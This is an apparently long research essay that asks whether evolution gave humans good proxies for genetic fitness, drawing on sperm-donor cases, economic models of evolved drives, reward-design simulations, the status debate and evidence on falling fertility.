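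Even the men who donate mostly seem to do so for reasons other than spreading their genes. UK donors largely act out of altruism, according to the HFEA. The HFEA thinks this partly because donors tend to live in areas at least as affluent as average and so are unlikely to need the money.

Meijer comes closest to an exception. He admits that an urge to reproduce is part of his motivation, and Stichting Donorkind's *Dagvaarding in kort geding* (2025) describes videos in which he praises life in a "tribe" of blood relatives who share the same DNA. But he also spoke of helping others and of enjoying one big family. In 2010, writing under a false name, he told a prospective mother that he wanted children of his own and that being a donor was no real substitute. He may have written that to reassure her, but it would be an odd thing to say if he wanted only gene copies. The 2023 summons also mentions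 a contest among mass donors over who can father the most children. Wanting to win it looks a lot like wanting status, so an ordinary drive may explain even this behaviour.

The example is much weaker as evidence of how many copies people lose. One determined man who evades the caps could leave hundreds of copies of his genome, and dynomight is right that no other strategy open to him comes close. Men in general couldn't do the same, because there aren't enough recipients. If all men donated, each would father an average of 0.008 children through donation, and one more child of his own would add 125 times as many copies.

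## Whether selection could have built better drives

Almost no man has a drive to donate sperm in order to spread his genes. The decomposition was poor from the start only if better drives could have evolved. If a drive for gene copies was never possible, people may have the best subgoals available, and these began to serve gene copying poorly when the environment changed.

### Designs that behave alike

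Suppose one woman in the ancestral environment enjoys food, sex and the company of her children. Another wants only copies of her genes, and works out that she has to eat, mate and look after her children to get them. If they behave the same way, they leave the same number of copies, so selection can't favour either design. Access to a sperm bank would have made them behave differently, but none existed. Hubinger and colleagues describe the same problem in maze agents, where different goals can produce the same behaviour.

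This holds even if the designs don't behave exactly alike. Chance also changes how common genes are, and in a population of 10,000 breeding adults it outweighs any advantage much smaller than about 1 in 20,000. A drive for gene copies would have needed a larger advantage than that, after subtracting the disadvantage of all the extra thinking.

This explains why a drive for gene copies wouldn't have displaced the ordinary drives, but not why the ordinary drives came first. In Yudkowsky's history, they came first because animals had tastes long before any of them could plan. The two designs also seem unlikely to have behaved alike everywhere, even among foragers, so other obstacles must have mattered too.

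### Results that arrive after death

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's reward circuits, points out that inclusive genetic fitness is observable only after a person is dead. Animals learn from reward by repeating whatever led to something good, so the good thing has to happen while they are alive to notice it. Many invertebrates die before they see their offspring.

Inherited drives avoid this problem. Mating with a sibling harms the young, and few animals could trace that harm back to their choice of mate. But animals that happened to find their siblings unattractive left healthier young, so the aversion spread without any animal learning the reason for it.

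The delay prevents people from learning to value fitness by experiencing it, but people can want things they will never experience. They write wills and worry about their reputation after death. So the delay can't be the whole explanation.

### Pointing at a learned concept

A person who wants gene copies needs some idea of what they are, and something in the genome has to connect that idea to motivation. Nobody had the idea until recently, and the connection would be hard to make anyway. Genes can build a detector for a simple pattern. Mice, for example, have an inborn circuit that makes them run for cover from a dark shape expanding overhead, which is often a bird of prey. But people learn abstract concepts from experience, and a gene can't specify in advance which connections in a particular brain will represent one.

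A participant in an online debate lists the conditions that selection would need to strengthen a desire for fitness. People would have to want fitness at least occasionally, because selection cannot strengthen a desire that nobody has. They would have to plan for it and carry out the plans, and the plans would have to succeed more often than ordinary behaviour. Genetic differences would also have to make people more or less prone to all this.

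Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, make a similar point about food. If some people like carrots slightly more than others do, selection will favour the people whose taste leaves them the most descendants, however complicated the causal route. Selection would need far more trial and error to build in knowledge of vitamin A and its effects. They note that a fairly complete description of basic grammar fits in a couple of dozen pages, whereas a summary of what is known about nutrition would fill thousands and would probably still be less useful than our tastes.

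### Forty thousand children

Suppose a person did want surviving descendants and tried to learn what produces them. Half of all children survive to adulthood, and some habit of feeding them raises this to 51 per cent. A standard formula gives the number of children, n, that she would have to observe with the habit, and again without it:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

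Here p₁ and p₂ are the two survival rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of seeing an effect that isn't there to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. With rates of 0.50 and 0.51, n is 7.84 × 0.4999 / 0.0001, or about 40,000.

A mother of ten who raised five children each way would expect a difference of 0.05 of a surviving child, while luck alone would typically produce a difference of about 1.6. Talking to the neighbours wouldn't help much, because a band with five births a year would need 16,000 years to produce the 80,000 children needed to detect the difference.

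A population has those numbers, and nobody has to do the comparison. If a gene inclines parents to the better feeding habit, 51 per cent of their children survive instead of 50, a relative advantage of 2 per cent. At that rate the gene goes from 1 per cent of the gene pool to half in about 230 generations, or less than 6,000 years. Parents end up with a taste for feeding children that way, and they don't need any belief about why it works.

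People can learn for themselves about things that happen often. Someone who eats a thousand meals a year soon learns which foods are filling. In *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, Robson (2001) considers people choosing among gambles with unknown odds, such as a row of slot machines (a bandit problem). If their utility is based on expected offspring, a simple rule of thumb lets them adapt quickly without any beliefs about probabilities. According to Samuelson and Swinkels, Robson argues that rewards attached only to descendants would give people too small a sample to learn from. Rewards for intermediate goals, such as eating certain nutrients, reduce the problem.

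Of the four obstacles, the shortage of data seems the hardest to overcome through intelligence. Even so, a person who wanted descendants could use her tastes as a guide. Samuelson and Swinkels recommend something like this to pregnant women, whose cravings may reflect what past foetuses needed. But a person must already have such tastes to use them this way, and once she does, a separate drive for descendants adds less.

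### Why an imperfect reasoner should enjoy eating

Economists have tried to work out which drives would be best for a creature with these limitations. In *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, Rayo and Robson (2012) treat selection as a principal, like an employer, that sets what its agent, the individual, values. The agent then chooses what to do. They ask why people care about anything except offspring, since this means sacrificing offspring for other goods.

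Samuelson and Swinkels answer with a model of a single decision, such as whether to eat something. An agent who accepts the food survives to reproduce with probability p, and one who refuses it survives with probability q. The agent sees only a noisy signal of each probability and turns both signals into estimates with the same rule. It values survival at 1, death at 0 and the act of eating at y. If δ is its estimate of p minus its estimate of q, it eats whenever

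y + δ > 0.

An agent with y = 0 eats only when it thinks eating will help it survive. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that the best value of y satisfies

E(p − q | δ = −y) = 0.

The agent should be indifferent between eating and refusing exactly when the two are equally safe on average. If it reads its signals correctly, the best value of y, its liking for food, is zero, so an agent that wants only to survive does better than one that also likes food. But if it misreads them, the best y is almost never zero.

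In one of their examples, p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the agent sees it exactly. The true value of q is one third, but the agent's signal about q is pure noise, also spread evenly from 0 to 1. The best y is then one third. The table shows how often agents with different appetites survive, and what happens if the same agents move to a world where skipping the food is much safer:

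| Agent | Survival when q = 1/3 | Survival when q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| No appetite (y = 0) | 50.0% | 78.3% |
| Best appetite for q = 1/3 (y = 1/3) | 52.5% | 65.1% |
| Always eats (y = 1) | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Knows p and q exactly, no appetite | 55.6% | 90.5% |

When skipping food is dangerous, a moderate appetite recovers nearly half of what the agent loses through ignorance, but the same appetite lowers its survival by 13 points when skipping is safe. So the harm a drive does today doesn't show that selection did a poor job, because the drive may have been the best one available in the ancestral environment.

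The result depends on the assumption that the agent must use one rule for all its signals. If selection could tailor the rule to each kind of signal, it would only have to produce agents that value survival and update their beliefs correctly. Samuelson and Swinkels defend the assumption with the argument about carrots and vitamin A. They also leave out any effect of other agents' behaviour. The model therefore shows why drives for intermediate goods would evolve if selection can't build in good beliefs, but it can't show that building them in was impossible.

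It does make some odd features of human drives less puzzling. The best y depends on the mistakes an agent makes when it is nearly undecided, so a valuable action may need no drive at all. People need no drive to court, for example, if they like sex and know how to get it. The same reasoning applies to fear. Suppose that each trip into a snake-infested swamp carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal bite and is otherwise uneventful, while a poisonous mushroom kills 2 times in 1,000 and otherwise makes the eater very ill. The mushroom is more dangerous each time, but whoever eats it will probably survive and learn to avoid it. Someone who wrongly thinks the swamp is safe gets no warning, and has a 63 per cent chance of dying within a thousand trips. An inborn fear of snakes is therefore more useful than one of mushrooms, even if it persists when somebody says there are no snakes.

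Temptation may also be a feature of well-designed drives. In another example, the best drive to eat a steak is three times as strong when the steak is on the table as when the agent would have to hunt for it, because the agent's beliefs about hunting are more informative than its beliefs about eating. People who put the cashews away before dinner feel this difference as a conflict with themselves. Samuelson and Swinkels argue that such conflicts aren't simply evolutionary errors or the result of a mismatch with modern life.

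### Rewards that differ from the objective

Selection can produce drives from scratch in computer simulations. In 1991 David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated creatures in a world with food, carnivores and obstacles. Each creature had one neural network that chose its actions and another that judged whether its situation was good or bad. Genes fixed the judging network for life but set only the starting point of the acting network. The world supplied no rewards, so each creature learned to do whatever its own judgements favoured. Early creatures judged situations so badly that they could learn to run towards carnivores, but over many generations selection produced creatures that judged food as good and carnivores as bad.

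The simulation shows that survival and reproduction alone can shape useful goals. But its judging network received only what the creature could see, so the simulation can't show whether selection would have favoured fitness itself as a goal.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, define the best reward for a given learner as the one that leads to the highest average fitness across a range of environments. Their learner lived in a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for each moment it wasn't hungry, and only eating relieved its hunger. Drinking didn't directly add to its fitness, but it couldn't eat while thirsty.

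Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 rewards over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The most successful one was:

| State | Reward |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Fed and thirsty | 1.0 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 0.5 |

Agents with this reward disliked thirst for its own sake, and they achieved much higher fitness than any agent whose reward depended only on being fed. An agent rewarded only for food can eventually learn that water leads to food, but it misses meals over the lifetime it spends learning this. The size of the thirst penalty mattered a lot. The best value was 0.04, and agents that valued drinking too highly spent so much time at the water that they didn't eat enough.

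In a second experiment, food came in boxes, and in one version the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the agent's life. The best of 54,000 rewards made opening a box slightly rewarding even when the agent got nothing to eat. These agents spent their early lives opening boxes, which looked like play, so they already knew how boxes worked when the food appeared. Agents rewarded only for eating still had to learn this.

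Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, studied how the benefit depends on an agent's limitations. Their simulated bird hunted for worms at the ends of three corridors. Whenever it ate one, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The designer cared only about the number of worms eaten, but could also reward the bird for doing things it hadn't done recently.

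When the bird couldn't plan at all, it moved at random, so the choice of reward made no difference. When it could look eight steps ahead, which was far enough to reach any worm, a reward for worms alone was the best possible. When it could plan, but less far than that, the extra reward helped a great deal and sometimes made up for looking two fewer steps ahead.

In another version, the bird could plan as far ahead as it liked but couldn't see a worm without standing on it. It also had no memory of where it had already looked. Sorg and colleagues measured how many worms different agents ate over 200,000 steps:

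| Agent | Worms per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewarded only for worms | 0.0086 |
| Moves at random | 6.0 |
| Best mix of rewards | 74.5 |
| Keeps track of where it has looked | 115.3 |

The bird that wanted only worms ate about one every 116,000 steps, far fewer than a bird that wandered aimlessly. The successful forgetful bird had a weight of 0.989 on novelty and only 0.147 on worms, so its designer could easily have mistaken it for a bird that cared little about eating.

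These experiments support the idea that a limited creature can leave more descendants by wanting things other than descendants. But in both papers the researchers searched through rewards systematically and chose which features the rewards could depend on, whereas selection can only keep variants that happen to arise. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limitations would gain nothing from a reward that differs from the designer's objective. Samuelson and Swinkels reach the same conclusion for agents with a perfect understanding of the world. So the case for subgoals gets weaker as a creature gets better at understanding and planning, and humans are unusually good at both.

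### Status as a counterexample

People's pursuit of status is surprising if the genome can't refer to learned concepts, a point Tyre uses in *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*. What counts as status varies widely between cultures and keeps changing, yet people recognise it and may plan for decades to get it, in careers that didn't exist among foragers.

Tyre later called the post badly written and restated his point more narrowly, as a reply to a claim he had sometimes heard: that evolution could instil only goals close to the senses, such as sweetness or orgasm, so a desire for fitness was impossible. Male sexual preferences fit that claim, since a man who learns that an attractive woman is infertile doesn't find her less attractive. Status seems to be an exception. Tyre says he couldn't list the sights and sounds that people want when they want status,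 and people seek prestige even on internet forums where they never see one another's faces. He concludes that selection can sometimes direct all of a person's planning ability toward an abstract aim. He accepts that evolution didn't align people to fitness, and he doesn't claim that alignment is easy.

Byrnes replies that the inborn part is much simpler than a concept of status. He proposes a drive called Approval Reward, which is active mainly when someone else, especially a friend or an idol, feels good or bad while thinking about and interacting with us. It starts with people who are physically present, and learning extends it to similar situations, such as praise from strangers online. He thinks this works because "I am happy" and "you are happy" share the idea of being happy, which gives the brain a starting point. Gene copies have no such link to anything a person feels.

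On this account, people can seek status without a single concept of it. Byrnes imagines Bob, who at lunch wants to sit at the popular table and at dinner dreams of being a film star. Bob plans for both, but nothing in his mind has to connect them. Similarly, a caveman could plan to get meat one day and vegetables another without a general idea of eating. Tyre answers that people pursue prestige in such varied forms that they seem likely to have an implicit concept of it. This variety is some evidence for his view, but a drive for approval combined with learning would produce much the same pattern.

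The two accounts predict different reactions to approval that brings no standing. Byrnes suggests that people may one day become addicted to flattering digital friends. If someone got plenty of approval from a machine and stopped caring what anyone else thought, the aim would probably be approval itself. If the flattery soon felt worthless because it brought no standing among people, that would favour Tyre's account.

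A commenter on Tyre's post thinks he has mixed up four things:

- Model-based motivation: people act on their understanding of the world, and not just on direct sensations.
- Long-term planning: they know what they want and follow plans for it over months or years.
- Unified purpose: their motives in some part of life all work towards a single end.
- Precise target: the end matches something that can be defined without looking at what people happen to pursue.

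The commenter thinks status-seeking clearly involves model-based motivation and long-term planning, but so does planning to have children. Yudkowsky's argument about a thousand separate desires was mainly about unified purpose and precise targets, which are rare. Most people have a collection of motives that are roughly about status, and nobody has defined status well enough to check whether people aim at exactly that. Inclusive genetic fitness has an independent definition, so it is easy to see that people miss it.

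Tyre's example shows that human planning can serve an aim that no simple sensation defines, so the claim that evolved goals must stay close to the senses is too strong. But it doesn't show that selection could have directed that planning at gene copies, because gene copies never produce feelings, whereas being liked does so every day.

### Grandchildren as a better target

People understood what grandchildren were, and could count them, long before they knew about genes. A critic of the missing-concept explanation therefore asks why people didn't evolve to want as many surviving grandchildren as possible, since that aim would track gene copies far better than a mixture of desires for comfort, status and cute babies. The critic feels slightly happier picturing two grandchildren than none, but less happy picturing a hundred, and says the wish to read books influences an ordinary day more than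 any thought of descendants.

The participant who listed the conditions for a drive for fitness replies that people probably do want grandchildren to some degree. If the wish is weak, that may be because people didn't carry out their plans for grandchildren or because the plans didn't work. This may be right, but then the missing concept isn't the whole explanation.

The simulated birds suggest one reason the plans might not have worked. A grandchild is decades away, and a creature that can't plan that far ahead does better with rewards that come sooner. But people do plan decades ahead for status, so the delay alone can't explain why they lack a strong drive for grandchildren. Feedback may matter more. A young musician gets applause or indifference every week, whereas someone planning for grandchildren gets hardly any sign of whether the plan is working for twenty years.

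Lack of time is a less convincing explanation. In a population of 10,000, a new mutation that gave its carriers a 2 per cent advantage could spread from a single copy to half the gene pool in about 500 generations, or 12,500 years, provided that chance didn't eliminate it early. The human ability to plan is much older than that. More likely, no small genetic change could produce a drive to maximise gene copies, or the drive would have added little because foragers who pursued food, sex and the care of children were already getting about as many grandchildren as they could. The second explanation is a milder form of the problem of designs that behave alike.

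A desire for grandchildren would probably have made people want larger families today, but even this better drive might not have led men to donate to sperm banks. Their ancestors would only have needed it to respond to grandchildren they could see and recognise. If it worked that way, descendants a man never met would not satisfy it. So evolution could perhaps have produced a better decomposition, but it could easily have left the same gap between what people want and what spreads their genes.

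### Several drives as a safeguard

Having many mediocre aims may have an advantage over having a single better one. Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure*, describe separate circuits in the hypothalamus for goals such as feeding, drinking and mating. Another brain region, the striatum, settles conflicts between these goals. They argue that each goal roughly approximates fitness, and that balancing the goals approximates it better than pursuing one to excess. They give addiction as an example of a brain stuck on a single goal.

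Neth's example with two attributes shows how much a second drive can help. The agent that cared only about x finished with a true utility of 4.25 out of a possible 6.64. If it also cares about y, but only a quarter as much as about x, it settles at x = 4 and y = 2, with a true utility of 6. If x is status and y is children raised, even a fairly weak wish for children prevents most of the loss.

Having several drives also makes a person harder to fool. If she did only what she believed would bring her descendants, anyone with a persuasive theory about descendants could manipulate her. Hunger and fear would still push her to eat and avoid danger, whatever theory she accepted.

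Kurth-Nelson and colleagues did not test the idea in their short commentary. Their example of addiction can be read as evidence for or against it, since some people become addicted despite having many drives. Having many drives also protects less well if one change disrupts several of them together. For example, a phone can supply substitutes for company, status and sex on the same evening.

Balancing drives against each other also cannot make up for something that all of them leave out. In Neth's example, the second drive helped because it was a drive for y, but people have no drive to donate gametes.

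## Whether the subgoals were wrong or too weak: evidence from human fertility

Hardly anybody has a drive to donate gametes, but most people have some drive that responds to children. Even so, people in rich countries have far fewer children than they could raise. Perhaps they pursue sex and status as hard as ever, but these no longer lead to children. Or perhaps they want children, but not very much compared with the other things they want. For dynomight's argument to hold, the first explanation must be the main one, because the second would mean that the drive for children is too weak, not that people have the wrong drives.

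If the link between sex and children broke, births should have fallen when effective contraception spread, and successful people should still have more sex than others but not more children. If the desire for children is weak, births should fall wherever children get in the way of something else people want, even if avoiding having them is unpleasant. The people whose other goals conflict most with having children should have the fewest.

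### Status, sex and children

In many small-scale societies, wealth and status bring a man more children. Some rulers had extreme numbers of children. Kanazawa (2003), in *Can Evolutionary Psychology Explain Reproductive Behavior in the Contemporary United States?*, mentions that the Moroccan emperor Moulay Ismail had at least 1,042. But *Disentangling wealth effects on fertility in 64 low- and middle-income countries* reports that many studies find no relation between wealth and fertility, or a negative one, especially among people who depend on markets.

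Daniel Vining thought the negative relation between social success and fertility was a serious problem for sociobiology, which explains social behaviour by evolution. His review, *Social versus reproductive success* (1986), found that people in modern urban societies had fewer children the more wealth, success and measured ability they had. The exceptions were people who had their children between 1935 and 1960, when birth rates were rising, and sociobiologists cited these cases most often. According to Kanazawa's summary, Vining's evidence included prominent and wealthy men in Japan and the United States, listed in *Who's Who* and the Forbes 400, who had no more children than the average for people born at the same time.

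Some of Vining's evidence counted surviving children per couple, which leaves out men who never find a partner. Hopcroft (2021) points to several studies in which men with higher personal incomes have more children, mainly because poor men are more likely to have none. Women with higher personal incomes have fewer children, which Hopcroft (2022) relates to the harsher trade-off women usually face between earning money and raising children. This fits the weak-desire explanation, which predicts that the people with the sharpest conflict between the two will have the fewest children.

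Kanazawa's own figures show how easily a study can miss the effect of marriage. Among 12,084 American men, he finds a correlation of −0.02 between income and number of children after adjusting for whether the men are currently married. That accounts for less than 0.05 per cent of the variation. But he also finds that richer men are much more likely to marry. If marriage is how income leads to children, the adjustment removes most of the effect he is looking for.

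A shrinking gap in family size between rich and poor men can also be misleading when everyone is having fewer children, because selection depends on relative differences. One extra child when the average is five gives the same relative advantage as 0.4 of a child when the average is two. Liu and Lummaa (2013) found that during Finland's long fall in fertility, the difference in lifetime children between high- and low-status men declined, but the strength of selection on status did not.

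So status still brings men some extra children, though nothing like what it brought Moulay Ismail. The next link to check is the one between status and sex. Pérusse (1993), in *Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies*, surveyed men in French-speaking Quebec about their children and their sex lives, and estimated how many conceptions each man would have caused without contraception. Kanazawa writes the measure as

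NPC = Σ [1 − (1 − p)^Pᵢ]

where NPC is the number of potential conceptions, p is the chance of conception each time a couple has sex, and Pᵢ is how often the man had sex with partner i. The sum runs over all his partners. If p is 0.03, a man who has sex 100 times with one woman scores 0.95, while a man who has sex ten times with each of ten women scores 2.6, because a woman who is already pregnant can't conceive again.

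After adjustment for age, the men's status had a correlation of zero with their number of children and 0.16 with their potential conceptions. Pérusse reports that status explained up to 62 per cent of the variation in potential conceptions, but a correlation of 0.16 explains under 3 per cent, so the larger figure presumably comes from a subgroup, and some subgroups had only 8 or 14 men. Pérusse found the whole sample of 433 people through acquaintances of students at two universities.

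Kanazawa repeated the test on a much better sample, using interviews from seven rounds of a national American survey between 1988 and 1996. Among 3,181 men, those with higher incomes reported more partners and more frequent sex. Women's income made no difference to their number of recent partners. The effect for men was small. Among unmarried men, an income one standard deviation higher was associated with 0.09 of a standard deviation more partners over five years.

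Kanazawa concludes that wealthy men would have more children if it weren't for contraception. This is plausible, but counting potential conceptions overstates how many children men would have. If five men sleep with the same woman in the same month, the measure counts a potential child for each of them, though only one could be the father. Kanazawa also suggests that men's brains have difficulty comprehending contraception, but men who buy condoms to avoid having children seem to understand what condoms do. Their desire for sex may work the same way with or without a condom, but that doesn't explain why they decide to use one.

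### Births fell before the pill

*The cultural evolution of fertility decline* compares several evolutionary explanations of small families. According to one of them, adaptive lag, natural selection never shaped people to choose the best family size. Sex produced children without anybody choosing, until modern contraception separated the two.

This account has trouble explaining how the decline began, because the pill did not arrive until 1960. According to Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002), in *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility*, births began to fall noticeably in most of Europe between 1880 and 1920, and in France at the start of the nineteenth century. *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions* describes the first transition as a fall from more than five children per mother to fewer than three. Much of that fall had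 already happened in many countries by 1960.

Couples in the 1880s could limit births through abstinence, withdrawal, abortion or condoms that were fairly unpleasant to use. To have fewer children, many of them must have given up some sex, or at least some enjoyment of it. This is close to the opposite of the familiar account, in which people pursue sex and have fewer children as a side effect. Whatever these couples preferred to a sixth child, they wanted it enough to give up some satisfaction of one of the strongest human drives.

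Modern contraception made it easier to have a small family and prevented many births that couples hadn't planned. But small families seem to have come more from a preference that people already had, which contraception helped them act on.

### Why richer parents might want fewer children

Kaplan and colleagues have a theory of what that preference was. They think people evolved to adjust how much they invest in each child to how much the investment pays. Foragers need years of practice to become good hunters, for example, so it made sense for their parents to feed them well into their teens. The theory goes roughly as follows:

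1. Among foragers, wealth was mostly food. A better-fed mother became pregnant again sooner, so extra wealth turned into extra children without anybody planning it.
2. Money and land broke this connection, since a family can get richer without its mothers eating any more.
3. Wage economies reward education, and there is always more education to buy. Parents therefore spend more on each child.
4. Adults also spend longer on their own training and on finding a suitable partner, so they start families later.
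5. Some of them start too late to have as many children as they wanted.

In step 3, the number of children a family can afford is its total spending on children divided by its spending on each child. A family with 120 units to spend can raise six children at 20 units each. If its budget doubles to 240 but its spending on each child rises to 120, it can raise only two.

Parents in this theory care a great deal about their children, and the more they insist on doing for each child, the fewer children they can have. A stronger drive to care for children could therefore lower the birth rate.

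Kaplan and colleagues report that data from a national American survey and from men in Albuquerque, New Mexico, give the theory a good deal of support. They say the tests were not definitive, because they did some of the analyses before developing the hypotheses.

### Do small families pay off later?

Small families wouldn't be a failure if they led to more descendants in the long run. Kaplan and Lancaster (2003) explain that selection should favour the balance between the number of children and the investment in each that produces the most descendants, which may need to be measured by counting grandchildren. A couple with two children will have as many grandchildren as a couple with four only if each of the two has twice as many children as each of the four.

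Hillard Kaplan and others tested this in an earlier study of about 7,100 Albuquerque men, published in 1995. Men from small families got more education and earned more, but they didn't have more children than men from large families. If family size made no difference to how many children the next generation had, a father of six could expect three times as many grandchildren as a father of two. Kaplan and colleagues cite this as evidence that modern fertility does not maximise fitness.

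Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, followed families for longer, using records of 14,000 people born in Sweden between 1915 and 1929 and their descendants. People who had few children had more successful descendants for up to four generations, and the benefit was greatest in families that were already well off. But this success didn't lead to more children, and small families ended up with fewer long-term descendants (Royal Society, *Small family size increases the wealth of descendants but reduces evolutionary success*, 2012).

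Collins explains in *Socioeconomic status versus fitness* that spending more on each child can improve a family's fitness only if someone in the family eventually uses the advantage to have more children. In the Swedish data, this did not happen often enough for the spending to improve fitness.

Four generations is a short time for selection, and inherited wealth might matter more in a famine than in twentieth-century Sweden. Many of the first generation in the Swedish study also had their children in the 1940s and 1950s, within the period that Vining considered unusual. Still, the Albuquerque and Swedish studies looked for the benefit in different countries and neither found it. Hopcroft says the consensus among behavioural ecologists and others is that the modern decline is maladaptive, although she argues that the evidence on men's incomes doesn't fit this view well.

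In *We Moderns Are Status-Mad*, Robin Hanson instead places the mistake in how people judge their own status. He argues that they go by absolute wealth, which worked when average wealth hardly changed but now leads them to overestimate their status. People who feel close to the top then invest in rising further and postpone children.

In a world with rulers like Moulay Ismail, this could have been a good bet. A man who gave up one child for a 1 in 500 chance of becoming a ruler with 1,000 children would gain one child on average. The bet works only if the winners then have enormous families, and the men in the Forbes 400 don't. Hanson later added that whatever prompted ancient kings to have many children must be missing today, and suggested that it might be having everyone around them obey. That would reconcile the theory with the family sizes of the Forbes 400, but it makes the theory hard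 to test. His idea also fits poorly with the finding that, within a country, men with higher incomes tend to have more children.

### What people say they want

The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have if she lived through her childbearing years at a given year's birth rates. A rate of about 2.1 keeps a population steady when few children die. In 2024 the rate was 1.41 in England and Wales and about 0.75 in South Korea, according to official figures. The rate slightly exaggerates the fall in fertility when women are postponing births, because the postponed births don't count towards that year's rate.

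Part of the shortfall comes from people who have fewer children than they want. In a survey of 14 countries that the UN Population Fund published in 2025, about one adult in five expected not to have the number of children they wanted, though some of them expected to have more. According to step 5 of Kaplan and colleagues' theory, people can miss a target they still care about because fertility falls with age and they find out too late.

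But the number of children people want is itself low. Suppose women in some country want 2.2 children on average, have 1.5 and could raise six. If they all had as many as they wanted, the average would rise by 0.7. That would stop the population from shrinking, but the average would still be 3.8 below what women could raise. Housing costs and late marriages can explain the gap of 0.7, but explaining the remaining 3.8 requires an account of why people who love children are satisfied with two.

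The stated wish is also hard to interpret. People may say that two children is ideal because their friends have two, or lower the number once they learn what childcare costs. So surveys can establish that the wish for some children is widespread, but not how much people would give up to have another.

### Did foragers have small families too?

Sotala holds that people have always limited their families and that foragers had fewer children than farmers. He goes further in the essay also titled *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*, borrowing Hanson's suggestion that wealth is making modern people more like foragers. If so, human drives still work as they did, and contraception has merely replaced infanticide and neglect.

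Evidence from several societies supports Sotala's claim that parents have long treated the number of children as something to decide. Besides the Ayoreo, he cites the Ache, foragers in Paraguay who killed about a fifth of their children, and the Tapirapé of Brazil, who allowed three children per family. Foraging parents had to carry small children from camp to camp and feed them into their teens, while children on farms could start working early.

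Ache women in the forest had about eight births each, and !Kung women in the Kalahari, whom anthropologists often use as the example of low forager fertility, had between four and five. These figures don't show that forager families were small by modern standards. The Tapirapé grew crops, so they aren't a good example of foragers.

The number of surviving children proves little about how many children people want, because any population that neither grows nor shrinks over the long run has about two per woman. If half of all children die before adulthood, for example, a woman with four births raises two, much like a modern family. The resemblance is also imperfect, since a rate such as England's, 1.4 births per woman with hardly any child deaths, is lower than foragers could have kept up for long.

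Biology also did much to limit family size. Kaplan and colleagues describe how breastfeeding and a mother's nutrition set the interval between births. Parents could adjust it too. According to *Ultimate Context of the Termination of Parental Investment*, !Kung mothers carried their children around for longer where there were more predators, and so conceived the next child later. In such conditions, waiting may well have increased the number of children who survived. The Swedish data suggest that modern couples who stop at two don't gain surviving children by doing so.

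The comparison therefore supports half of Sotala's claim. People probably weigh children against other things much as their ancestors did, but doing so used to leave them with roughly as many descendants as conditions allowed, and now it leaves them with far fewer. Sotala accepts that birth rates below replacement might count as a larger shift than he otherwise describes, but he gives more weight to the fact that most people still want children, partly because the decline is recent and may not last.

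### Is selection repairing the gap?

If some people want children more than others do, and the difference is partly genetic, people who want more of them should become more common. How fast depends on heritability, the share of the differences between people that is due to genetic differences. A standard formula from animal breeding is

R = h²S

where h² is the heritability of a trait, S is how far the average parent, weighted by number of children, exceeds the population average, and R is the change in the next generation.

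Take a population in which people have 1.5 children on average, with a variance of 1.5. If we weight people by their number of children, the average rises to 2.5, because people with none drop out and people with four count four times. So S is 1, and each generation gains as many children as the heritability. Estimates of heritability differ between populations and methods, so the table tries three values, with 30 years to a generation:

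| Heritability of number of children | Gain per generation | Time to get from 1.5 to 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 180 years |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 90 years |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 60 years |

This is surprisingly fast, and it supports Shoshannah Tekofsky's view that selection will catch up. But the formula assumes that everything else stays the same, and births have recently fallen much faster than they rise in the table. A gene associated with large families today may have no effect on family size in 2100, when people may be avoiding children for different reasons.

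Selection would favour anything that leads people to have more children, including carelessness with contraceptives, so it wouldn't necessarily favour a love of children. Fieder (2022) looks for traits associated with having more children in 4,991 men and 5,326 women from a long-running study in Wisconsin, and includes a genetic score for cognitive ability. The study analyses income, education and religiousness together, which is sensible because a devout person may also leave school earlier. But these associations only indicate where selection might be acting, and the results may not apply elsewhere because nearly all the participants were white.

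*Current global status of male reproductive health* suggests that selection for genes that promote high fertility has weakened, and that assisted conception may keep genes for poor fertility in the population. Selection can still favour wanting children. When nearly every couple can have the two children they want, being able to have ten gives no advantage, but wanting three does. Fertility clinics make the ability to conceive matter even less and the desire for children matter more, because they help people who want children enough to go through treatment.

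So selection may well be strengthening the desire for children, but too slowly for anyone to notice yet. Even if the desire becomes strong enough, that change will have come after the link between sex and children broke, so the original drives were still flawed.

### What culture contributes

Birth rates can halve within two generations. Genes can't change nearly that fast, so culture and economic conditions must account for almost all of the decline. Vining reaches a similar view about human traits in general, even though his interest in natural selection gave him good reason to look for it.

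Low fertility can also sustain itself. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* points out that children in modern economies no longer help to pay for themselves, and that small families leave fewer relatives to help with the next generation. Someone with five siblings may have a dozen people to leave a baby with, while an only child married to another only child has at most the baby's four grandparents. Births may therefore stay low for different reasons than those that first made them fall.

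Culture can also lead people to have more children. *The Anthropology of Childhood*, which Sotala cites, says that people have many children when relatives share the work and the children soon become useful, as in farming villages. Such villages may also have some customs that protect mothers and babies and others that quietly permit abortion.

It is much harder to say how much of today's childbearing is due to culture. Suppose women had six children on average in 1850 and have 1.5 now. Culture and economics may explain the whole drop of 4.5, but we still wouldn't know whether the remaining 1.5 come from an inborn desire, from upbringing or from both. To separate these causes, we would need to study people who grew up with no expectations about parenthood, and no such people exist. The desire for children seems unlikely to be wholly cultural, since societies with very different customs all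 have it in some form. But dynomight may be right that parents teach some of it.

### A weak drive or the wrong exchange rate

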